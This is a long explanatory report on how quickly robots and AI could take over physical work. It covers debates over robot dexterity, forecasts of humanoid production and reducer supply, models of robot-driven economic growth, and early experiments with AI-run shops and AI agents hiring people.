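Even a robot that works can spread slowly. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss Starship's meal-delivery robots, which travel on sidewalks. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, saw them six years earlier and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects some mix of repairs, human upkeep and thin profits.

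He also expects many employers to choose simpler machines over humanoids. If a cheap arm bolted to the floor can do 90% of a job, the employer can hire a person to bring it boxes of parts. A humanoid that could fetch its own boxes would have to cost less than the arm and the person together.

### Whether robots need a human sense of touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are training humanoid robots on the wrong data. Tesla and Figure, for example, plan to train theirs largely on videos of people using their hands. A video shows how fingers move but doesn't record the pressure on the skin or the force in the muscles. Brooks doubts that a robot can learn dexterity without this information, however many videos it is trained on.

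Neural networks learned to recognize speech and images from huge amounts of data, and companies hope they will learn dexterity the same way. Brooks replies that engineers had already spent decades learning to record, store and transmit sound and pictures in a form that kept what people need to understand them. Nobody has done the same for touch. Teleoperation doesn't solve this, because operators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Some laboratories are working on the problem. At MIT, for example, a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand and feels some of the forces on its joints while its touch sensors record data.

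Brooks describes a video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes about four times as long. This suggests that speed depends heavily on touch. She still lights the match, even though nobody had trained her to work with numb fingers.

A fourfold slowdown makes the work more expensive for an employer but not impossible. A robot that costs $4 an hour and works at a quarter of a person's speed costs $16 for the work a person does in an hour, which is still less than a $30 hourly wage. The comparison with the woman understates the robot's disadvantage, because she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense force through her muscles.

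Binder accepts that robot hands are far worse than human ones but thinks most jobs don't need hands as good as a person's. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, can farm, weld and do construction work. A robot can also have a tool fixed to its arm, so it doesn't need fingers to grip a drill or pull a trigger. Automatic screwdrivers already detect a badly aligned screw from its resistance.

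Employers can also change the work to suit the machine. Brooks himself gives the example of warehouses, which found that suction cups could pick up soft packages quickly, so packaging materials and suction cups developed together. Similarly, a new factory could use parts that slot into place and connectors that a simple gripper can join. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs.

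Brooks and Binder disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Brooks is criticizing the claim that a humanoid could take over a person's job without any change to the workplace, which would require nearly human dexterity. Binder is asking whether some combination of machines could produce the same goods, assuming an AGI controls them. Brooks expects that the useful humanoids of the future will look like neither today's models nor people.

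The evidence since Brooks wrote his essay in 2025 favors Binder on light handling. Brooks pointed to a list of household challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, which included hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within months, using cameras and simple grippers. *π0.7* includes some of the same tasks, such as turning a shirt inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. Holson has since published a harder list that nobody has completed. Much of Brooks's argument also still holds, because few robots have been shown doing forceful work or using tools by feel.

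Care work raises a separate safety problem. Brooks warns that full-size walking humanoids are dangerous to stand beside, because they recover their balance by driving powerful motors hard and can still fall. A robot helping someone out of bed would have to be within arm's reach and might have to support their weight.

### The tasks that resist automation

Binder guesses that a few percent of the tasks in his industrial economy would be beyond today's machines, even with AGI in control. A larger share would be possible but awkward for them, especially in buildings and with equipment designed for people.

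Robots have the most trouble with tasks that people do by feel in places they can't see, such as tightening a fastener deep inside a cabinet, and with routing cables and other floppy parts. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires for a car's electrical system, but no machine can lay out the whole bundle. Each wire bends differently, designs vary, and human labor has been cheap enough that manufacturers had little reason to automate the work.

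Builders can avoid many of these tasks in new plants. They can assemble and test a room of electrical equipment in a factory, then deliver it as one unit. If part of a machine fails, a robot can swap out the whole module and send it to a workshop with room to repair it. These methods do little to help with a cable inside the wall of an existing house. People will still do that work until robots improve or someone replaces the building, which may take decades.

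### How many people the last tasks would employ

Economists sometimes call tasks that hold back the rest of production "weak links." In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, automation speeds up growth surprisingly slowly because output still depends on the tasks people do, even after machines have taken over most of the others. The physical tasks left to people after the rest of a process is automated could keep human labor essential for a long time.

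Binder thinks the tasks that still need people would hold back growth less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could all move to that one, and the same workforce could then support up to 20 times as much output. If the remaining share were 1%, it could support up to 100 times as much. He expects people to have found ways to automate the last tasks by then. His figure is a limit on output and doesn't imply that growth would be fast, so it is compatible with the slow acceleration that Jones and Tonetti find.

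Lee thinks the last 1% would need far more people than you would expect from that percentage, because it is scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces. If a process depends on ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the robot needs help.

Lee made this argument in a debate with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems. The debate was about what she calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labor. Cotra suggested that well before that point, a few thousand people and millions of robots might be enough to support a large AI population. Lee thought it would take more like tens of millions of people, though he was unsure of the number and neither of them had counted the tasks.

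Suppose machines take over 99% of the work at a site, but the rest is so scattered that someone has to be there at all hours to do it. A week has 168 hours, so covering the site takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The table assumes that the economy grows by adding more sites of the same size.

| Former workers per site | People needed for 1% of the work | People needed with someone always on site | Growth in output before workers run short |
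|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 4.2 | About 5 times |
| 100 | 1 | 4.2 | About 24 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 times |

Binder's arithmetic works as he describes at the largest site. At the smallest site, the remaining 1% of the work still requires a fifth of the former workforce, who spend most of their time waiting. If ten of these small sites were close enough to share 4.2 people, the existing workforce could support about 48 times as much output.

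Binder's version assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks and get to where they are done. An office worker in Ohio can't work at the mine in Chile without moving there, and may need training and a visa first. Lee assumes that the work can't wait and that one person can't cover many sites. Neither assumption holds for some jobs. A mine can save routine maintenance for a monthly visit, but a burst pipe needs someone the same day.

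Lee and Binder also have different economies in mind. Lee is thinking of a modern civilization with all its products and supply chains, while Binder's industrial economy makes mainly machinery, materials and energy. Binder's economy would have fewer kinds of workplace, and its owners could build new ones close together.

The remaining workers might also do their part better. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that when a machine takes over some of a person's tasks, the person can give more attention to the rest, which makes the product more valuable if it depends on each step going well. Its examples are managers, radiologists and lawyers, but the same could apply to a repair technician who no longer has to write reports or order parts. A technician who spends most of the day waiting for a robot to fail gains much less.

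How many people stay on site would depend on what a delay costs. Suppose a stopped mine loses $50,000 an hour and the nearest technician is four hours away. Each breakdown that needs human hands would cost $200,000 just in the wait for the technician to arrive. Keeping someone there day and night takes 4.2 full-time workers, who would cost about $260,000 a year at $30 an hour, so two such breakdowns a year would justify the expense. A telephone company with one broken line could wait until morning to send someone, because the delay would cost it little.

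## How fast robots can be manufactured

Even robots that could do all of these jobs would replace few people until companies had built many of them. A new AI copy needs only an available computer, but each additional robot needs its own frame, battery, motors and gears, which a factory has to put together.

If a laboratory released software tomorrow that could control a robot as skillfully as people control their bodies, there would be very few robots to run it. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and shipped about 38,000 more in the first nine months of 2026. If all 54,000 worked around the clock at human speed, they would do the work of about 230,000 full-time employees, compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

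AI technology also improves faster than robot technology, according to Davidson and Hadshar in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion. They estimate that computing per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every year or less, while robots take perhaps one to four years to become twice as efficient. Running many more AI copies eventually requires new chips too, but a data center can switch its existing chips to a new task at once.

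### What companies make now

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière, of the research organization Epoch AI, estimated the world's output of five types of robot. The doubling times for output are based on the trend between 2022 and 2025.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
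| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |

If these trends continued until 2031, companies would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière don't trust that number. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because customers already use quadrupeds for inspection and security. Entry-level quadrupeds cost about $1,600, after Chinese companies undercut the American maker Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

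Later counts suggest that humanoid production kept growing quickly in 2026, though they disagree on the numbers. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two research firms' counts of shipments: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics had counted 5,100 a year earlier, so the firm's figures still imply a doubling about every six months.

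Counterpoint then counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The first two quarters averaged about 11,000, so output would now be doubling about every eight months. One quarter is too short to show that growth has slowed.

The totals depend heavily on which robots are counted. The International Federation of Robotics, which leaves out consumer and military models, found only about 7,000 sales in 2025 (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, 2026). *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026) reports the Chinese company's claim that it made 5,000 "personal robots" for consumers in two weeks. At that pace it would make 130,000 a year, more than three times Counterpoint's nine-month worldwide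 total.

These totals don't measure how much work the robots do. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve or guide visitors in places such as shops and amusement parks, while factories and warehouses were mostly still running trials. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) argues that mass production in China has outrun proven demand. If amusement parks and laboratories soon have all the humanoids they want, growth could stall until the robots are useful enough for factories.

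### How much a surge in demand could speed up production

A robot that could do most manual work for less than a human wage would attract far more buyers than today's humanoids do. To estimate how quickly manufacturers could respond, Denain and Rivière looked at cases where war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after demand rose. The last column is the ratio of the two.

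| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | About 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
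| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times | About 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes both drones and synthetic rubber. Rubber grew fastest because the United States started with almost no synthetic rubber industry, and building one still took four years.

The output of quadruped robots, for example, doubles every ten months, so it grows about 2.3 times a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.2 to 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to seven months, which is close to the five to eight months that Denain and Rivière report. They expect a doubling every 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots, whose output grows much more slowly.

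One scenario for humanoids assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027, when output has reached 200,000 a year and growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months. Three years of growth at the faster wartime rates would then raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

It's unclear whether wartime production is a good guide to how fast robots could be manufactured. Robots that could replace manual workers would be worth far more than tanks, so investors would spend more to get them. But governments at war could order car factories to make tanks, while a robot company would have to buy or rent the factories.

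### Factories and gears

The other way to estimate future output is to ask what manufacturers would run out of first. New factories take time to build, even for a company with unlimited money. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could realistically be built in six to nine months if the need were urgent. A new plant in the West usually takes two years or more, but converting a car factory in the United States takes six to ten months.

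One estimate of the factory space robots need is based on a 70,000-square-foot plant in the United States owned by the robot maker Agility. The plant makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, though Agility's target is 10,000. If the plant reaches 60% of that target, making 10 million humanoids a year at the same output per square foot would require about 110 million square feet, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. At the plant's current best rate of 500 a year, it would require about 250 such factories. The estimate of 20 factories is still reasonable, because car plants already make about as many vehicles per square foot as it assumes for robots.

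Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. A motor spins fast with little force, and the reducer turns this into the slow, strong movement needed to lift a limb.

A typical humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six planetary reducers, used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, used in joints such as the elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry gets any. Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators (powered moving parts) in each hand, and robots with hands this dexterous could need three times as many reducers or more.

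Reducer makers can expand production without building anything like a chip factory, because the parts need micrometer rather than nanometer accuracy and no clean room. Denain and Rivière think output could easily double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. In a surge, it could grow 10 to 30 times.

Tesla has begun making its Optimus humanoid in converted car-assembly areas in California and aims for 20,000 a week by late 2027, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026). That is about a million a year, twice what the world's present reducer output could support and five times what Denain and Rivière expect all companies together to be making by then. Elon Musk told investors to expect slow growth at first.

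Denain and Rivière's final estimate is lower than the one based on wars because of the need for factories and gears. If demand surges at the end of 2027, manufacturers spend much of 2028 building capacity and have only about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by then, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. They also expect output of 8 to 15 million quadrupeds a year by then.

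All of this depends on the surge in demand. Other forecasts for 2030 are lower. Smart Analytics expects 500,000 humanoids that year, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Denain and Rivière also assume that people design, run and staff the factories.

### From yearly output to a billion robots

Even 10 million robots a year would be few compared with the world's billions of manual workers. How soon robots could do most of the work depends on how quickly production keeps growing after that. The table starts with 10 million robots made in 2030, at the top of the plausible range, and shows the total made since the start of that year, without subtracting scrapped robots.

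| End of year | Total if output doubles every year | Total if output doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 2034 | 310 million | 84 million |
| 2036 | 1.27 billion | 155 million |
| 2038 | – | 269 million |
| 2044 | – | 1.19 billion |

The total passes one billion in 2036 if output doubles every year, and in 2044 if it doubles every three years, which is about the current average across the five types of robot. If manufacturers make only 1.5 million robots in 2030, the total reaches a billion in 2039 with yearly doubling and in 2052 with three-year doubling.

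Scrapping worn-out robots makes little difference when production grows quickly, because most of the robots are new. If every robot wears out after three years, as Todd assumed, production that doubles every year still brings the number of working robots to a billion in 2036. If production doubles every three years instead, so many robots wear out that the number doesn't reach a billion until 2047.

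Employers may need far fewer than a billion robots to replace a billion workers. A robot that works around the clock at human speed replaces 4.2 full-time employees, so about 240 million robots could do the work of a billion. In the table, the total passes that number in 2034 with yearly doubling and in 2038 with the slower rate. But the advantage disappears if a robot runs for 12 hours a day at half a person's speed, since it then replaces only about one worker, or if the job needs someone for only one shift.

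### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all the work in mines, power stations and factories, they could also build more robots. The number of available workers would then no longer limit robot production, which could keep growing as the new robots helped build more.

Binder estimates the speed of this process from the US input-output tables for 2017. He explains the method in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series from 2026. The tables cover purchases among 398 industries, and related data show how much equipment each one uses and how fast it wears out. All of an industry's output has to go somewhere:

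Output = materials used up by other industries + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

An industry that grows by 60% a year needs 60% more equipment each year, so faster growth requires more new equipment. Binder looks for the highest growth rate at which every industry can still get everything it needs.

Suppose a simplified economy has $100 of machines and buildings and makes $150 of goods a year. It uses up $80 of those goods as materials and $10 to replace worn-out equipment. If the remaining $60 all goes into new equipment, the economy grows at 60% a year, and with continuous reinvestment it doubles in about 14 months. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers, a limit that robots would remove.

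Binder starts with free labor, then adds the costs one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times.

| Costs included | Plants keep their current hours | Plants run day and night, with realistic downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and compute | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Plus time for building and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
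| Plus goods for people to consume | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Robots cost $30,000 each in these figures and barely slow growth, because they make up only about 1.4% of output in the expanding economy, while construction and machinery make up more than a third. With plants running day and night, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before the later costs in the table are included. Binder writes in his shorter article that such an increase would not significantly affect growth, which his own figures don't quite support.

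Clean energy would also slow growth. An economy powered entirely by solar panels and batteries would double in about a year and a half, and one powered by nuclear plants slightly faster. The table's figure, before Binder adds delays or consumption, is 0.9 years.

### The first few years

An economy can't grow at these rates immediately, because it first has to change what it makes. The United States produces plenty of meals, haircuts and office space but not enough machine tools and metal. Binder modeled how the country could shift production while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Machinery output can double within months because it starts so low. Doubling energy output takes much longer, because power plants are expensive and already supply a large part of the economy.

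Even if the owners of industry reinvest everything above today's consumption, energy output can't double in the first two years. With more realistic savings and construction times, Binder expects the first doubling to take about four years and the second another two. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run day and night. These years count from the arrival of AI that can do all the work, including physical work.

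Binder estimates robot numbers from national accounts, while Denain and Rivière start from factories and parts and get broadly similar numbers for the first few years. This is some evidence that Binder's early numbers are physically possible, but both estimates assume enormous demand for capable robots.

### Whether the doublings would get faster

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that robots could double their numbers in about a year at first, though elsewhere in their note they say, more cautiously, a "few years." One of their estimates is based on the ratio of physical capital to annual output. US manufacturing uses about $5.40 of physical capital for each $2.60 it produces in a year, so it could reproduce that capital in about two years. They expect AI management and round-the-clock work to shorten that time.

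They think later doublings would be faster because companies learn to make products more cheaply as they make more. If robots and the machines that build them cost half as much to make, the same factories can turn out twice as many. They estimate, based on other industries, that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Todd assumes each doubling cuts costs by 20%, which falls in the middle of this range because about three such cuts halve the cost.

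Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and ten doublings take about 5.4 years, compared with ten years if the doubling time stayed constant. If the doubling time halves only after every five doublings, ten take 7.5 years. Ten doublings would turn 10 million robots into about 10 billion, more than the number of people alive.

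Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or even days. As evidence that this is physically possible, they point out that rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. But unlike animals, robots can't be produced without mines, chip factories and power stations. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its conclusions.

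Construction time makes this acceleration harder. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model in which new equipment starts producing only after a delay:

Growth rate = yearly output per dollar of equipment × e^(−growth rate × delay)

Suppose each dollar of equipment makes $2 of new equipment a year. If the new equipment starts producing immediately, the economy doubles every 4.2 months. If factories take six months to build, it doubles every 7.3 months. Making equipment twice as productive would cut the doubling time to 2.1 months without the delay, but only to 4.9 months with it. Cheaper robots therefore speed up growth less and less unless factories can also be built faster.

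### Why growth could be slower

Binder's estimate assumes that a robot economy would use the production methods of 2017. He considers this assumption cautious, because companies designed those methods around human workers. A mine without people needs no offices, payroll system or drivers' cabs. When he allows companies to change their methods, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

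Of these changes, Binder is most confident about getting rid of offices and other facilities for workers. Another large gain comes from bringing back older methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed far more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which would be worthwhile if robot labor were almost free. He is less confident about comparing products across 70 years, because many have changed. The faster estimate also assumes AI eliminates all the time companies spend on permits and other regulation, and that crews build at the fastest speeds anyone has demonstrated.

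The tables can also hide shortages, because they group many products into one industry. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that production of the most advanced computer chips would be hard to double every year, since it needs complicated equipment with long delivery times. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the equipment needed to hold back the economy, but said he hadn't investigated this in detail. A small part can still limit production, as reducers do. They are a small part of a robot, but they limit how many robots companies can make.

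Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others answered that owners could reinvest it in more factories or use it in an arms race. That is possible, but yearly doubling would then depend on people wanting to expand industry long after it can meet ordinary consumer demand. If they lose interest sooner, growth will slow even though the machines could keep up the pace.

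The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair description of the input-output model, which assumes full automation and then calculates the maximum speed of growth. The model therefore can't show how soon robots will be able to do the work, or whether governments will let companies build that fast.

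Binder accepts that regulation would slow the spread of robots but thinks competition would prevent it from blocking them permanently. If one American state banned them, the factories would move to another. If the United States refused them and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. According to Forethought's summary of the interview, yearly doubling would continue even under heavy regulation.

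Slow construction alone would not prevent rapid growth in his model. If capital spent on buildings took two years on average to become useful, the economy would still double in about 1.4 years. But that figure applies only to projects that governments eventually allow. A power line that a local council rejects never becomes useful, and a limit on new mines could hold back every industry that needs their metal.

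Governments have already begun to restrict robots for reasons other than jobs. In July 2026, the United States restricted parts and some finished Chinese robots, citing national security. These restrictions could also slow American factories that depend on Chinese parts. Even if Binder is right that some country would always allow the build-out, robots would not immediately reach building sites in countries that kept them out. Workers there could keep selling their labor for jobs that can't move abroad.

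## Why demand for human hands may rise before it falls

Until capable robots are plentiful, cheap AI could make manual workers more valuable. Most physical projects also need people to design them, order materials and schedule the work. If AI can do those jobs for almost nothing, contractors have more money left for manual workers and may have to compete for them.

### When planning becomes cheap

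Suppose a town has 100 heat pump workers. Each installation takes 10 hours of planning and 10 hours of manual work, and extra planning can't make up for missing manual work. Half of the workers plan and half install. Each works 40 hours a week, so together they complete 200 installations a week. Customers pay $800 for the labor on each installation, so everyone earns $40 an hour.

An AI system then takes over the planning for $10 per installation. The planners lose their jobs, but the town still has only 50 installers, so it can't install any more heat pumps than before. If customers still pay $800, that leaves $790 for the installer's ten hours. Contractors who want more business have to hire installers away from one another, which could push the wage as high as $79 an hour.

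At that wage, the planners have a good reason to learn to install heat pumps. If all 50 do, the town can complete 400 installations a week, but the price has to fall until customers want that many. The last two rows of the table show what happens if a small price cut is enough and what happens if a large one is needed.

| Situation | Installations per week | Price of planning and labor | Manual wage per hour | Total weekly pay |
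|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the planning | 200 | $800 | $40 | $160,000 |
| AI plans, no planners retrain | 200 | $800 | $79 | $158,000 |
| AI plans, all retrain, strong demand | 400 | $500 | $49 | $196,000 |
| AI plans, all retrain, weak demand | 400 | $300 | $29 | $116,000 |

Installers earn more than before until the planners have retrained. If retraining takes three years, the shortage of installers could last about that long. After that, installers stay better paid than before only if customers will buy 400 installations at more than $410 each.

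The gain is also smaller for work that needs little planning. If a roof takes one hour of planning for every ten hours of manual work, having AI do the planning for free raises the most a contractor can pay roofers from $40 to $44 an hour. In Binder's breakdown of an industrial economy, about a third of the work is manual. If everyone earned the same and AI did the rest for free, employers could triple manual wages without spending more on labor. But if all the displaced workers could do manual jobs, three times as many people would compete for them.

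Robots limit how far wages can rise. A contractor who can rent enough capable robots at $30 per human-equivalent hour won't pay an installer $79.

### AI instructions for manual workers

AI could also help manual workers get more done. In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar call the first stage AI-directed human labor, in which people do the physical work while AI tells them how. A worker might wear a phone so that an AI system could watch, listen and suggest the next step. The AI could use the same recordings to improve a factory's layout, or change everyone's tasks on a building site when a delivery is late. This stage needs better software but no new robots, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before fully automated factories.

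They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | About 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People who lose office jobs take up manual work |

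The estimate for individual workers seems high. It assumes that AI could bring an average worker close to the level of someone who outperforms more than 99% of their coworkers. Part of that person's advantage comes from strength, dexterity and years of practice, which spoken instructions can't supply. Top firms may also have better machines, an advantage that instructions can't give other firms, so Davidson and Hadshar assume that firms catch up less fully than workers do.

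Multiplying the three gains also assumes that they don't overlap, but firms are well run partly because their workers know what to do. If each gain were half as large, output would rise 4.5 times instead of tenfold. That increase would still be enormous, but it could happen only once. People would then be working about as efficiently as they can, so further growth would require more workers or robots. Davidson and Hadshar also expect regulation and people's ability to adapt to affect how quickly employers start using the system.

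AI instructions could delay the point at which robots become cheaper than people. In the earlier example, a robot cost $4 an hour and did half as much work as a person, so a buyer with coordination costs of $3 an hour would pay a human wage of up to $5. If instructions double the person's output, the robot does only a quarter as much work as the person, and robot work equal to one human hour costs $16. Even if the instructions cost another $1 an hour, the buyer would pay a wage of up to $12. The gain is smaller if the same AI also makes the robot faster.

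A worker who produces twice as much won't necessarily earn twice as much. Davidson and Hadshar think manual wages might rise at this stage, but are unsure because many more people could be looking for manual work. They also suggest that pay might become more equal, since workers who follow the same instructions can replace each other more easily. An electrician with twenty years of experience could lose some of the extra pay for that experience if a beginner with a headset could do the same repair.

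### A trial with beginners

The largest public trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory work found little benefit for beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of biology procedures (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

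Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

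People with AI did tend to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. But over the eight weeks, they became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool instead of describing it in writing.

The trial only partly tested AI-directed labor. Participants had to ask for help, and although 60% of those with AI uploaded pictures, the AI did not watch them work, so it couldn't point out mistakes they hadn't noticed. The organizers trained them only in safety and the use of AI, whereas an employer would normally show a new worker around. Models newer than those of mid-2025 may teach better. A closer test would give some warehouse workers or mechanics an AI that watches through a camera and corrects them as they work, then compare their output with that of coworkers under ordinary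 supervision.

The results still cast doubt on the idea that AI will quickly turn office workers into skilled manual workers. Slow retraining would be bad for output but good for people who already have the skills. In the heat-pump town, installers earn $79 an hour only while the planners can't install heat pumps, so the worse AI is at teaching them, the longer the high wage lasts.

### A boom in construction and factory work

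The hiring boom Binder forecasts comes from a shortage of factories as well as workers. An automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and wouldn't need workers to run it, so investors would want many at once. People would have to build the first ones, and rising prices could also bring back idle factories that rely on human workers.

Suppose 1,000 people spend a year building a factory that then makes 10,000 robots a year, each able to do one person's construction work. The project adds 1,000 jobs in its first year, but by the end of the second, its robots can do the work of 10,000 builders. If the robots could pack boxes but not do construction, the next factory would also need 1,000 people to build it, and the boom in building jobs would last longer.

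In Binder's model, there are tens of millions of robots within about four years of the arrival of AI that can do all the work. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who started when the boom began might finish just as robots were becoming common. Apprentices earn money while they train, but they would miss most of the years when a qualified electrician could charge the most, so people who already had the skills would benefit more.

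Data centers are a smaller example of demand for AI creating manual work, because they need electricians and pipefitters long before the computers can run. Higher wages in those trades would fit Binder's forecast, but they wouldn't be enough to show that cheap AI thinking had made manual work more valuable. Any building boom raises electricians' pay, even one in which people do all the planning.

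### Shops run by AI

A few AI systems have already hired people for physical work, mostly in experiments. Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI systems run real businesses, began with a vending machine in the offices of the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by an AI agent called Luna. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending emails or paying bills, without a person approving each one.)

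Luna found painters on Yelp and hired gig workers to fit out the shop, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna then advertised for permanent staff and interviewed them by phone. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes employees greeting customers and restocking shelves while Luna handled prices, stock and suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay.

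Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI bot, $100,000 and told it to build a profitable business. After four months Luna had three employees and had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent is $7,500 a month, which would explain $30,000 of the loss if Luna paid it from the same money. If losses continued at the same rate, the remaining $38,000 would last about two and a half months. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers. Andon Labs still plans to keep the shop open for the full three-year lease, so the jobs depend more on its research budget than on sales.

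The painters and shop assistants did work that Luna couldn't. But a boutique with a human manager would have hired them too, so the AI mainly replaced the manager. AI managers would create additional manual work if they allowed shops to open that couldn't afford a human manager, but Andon Market hasn't yet shown that they can.

Luna's management also created work for the staff. It approved every request for time off, which sometimes left nobody to open the shop. One employee told The New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and suggested cooking them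 in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode, according to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

Correcting these mistakes is a coordination cost. If an employee who earns $25 an hour spends an hour a day correcting the AI manager, the shop loses $25 of work a day. AI direction will make manual workers more productive only when correcting it takes them less time than planning the work themselves.

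### Websites where AI agents hire people

The website RentAHuman launched in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for tasks that need a body. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search the list through a software connection, post a task and release the payment after checking proof that the work is done.

On Rent-a-Human, a site where AI agents hire people, workers signed up much faster than employers. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported the site's early claim that it had more than 81,000 people and about 80 active agents, roughly 1,000 people per agent. One of the first offers was $100 to hold a sign saying that an AI had paid the person to hold it. The Decoder described the site as probably a joke. In Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI*, a reporter applied for a job describing the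 taste of cheese and had not been hired by publication.

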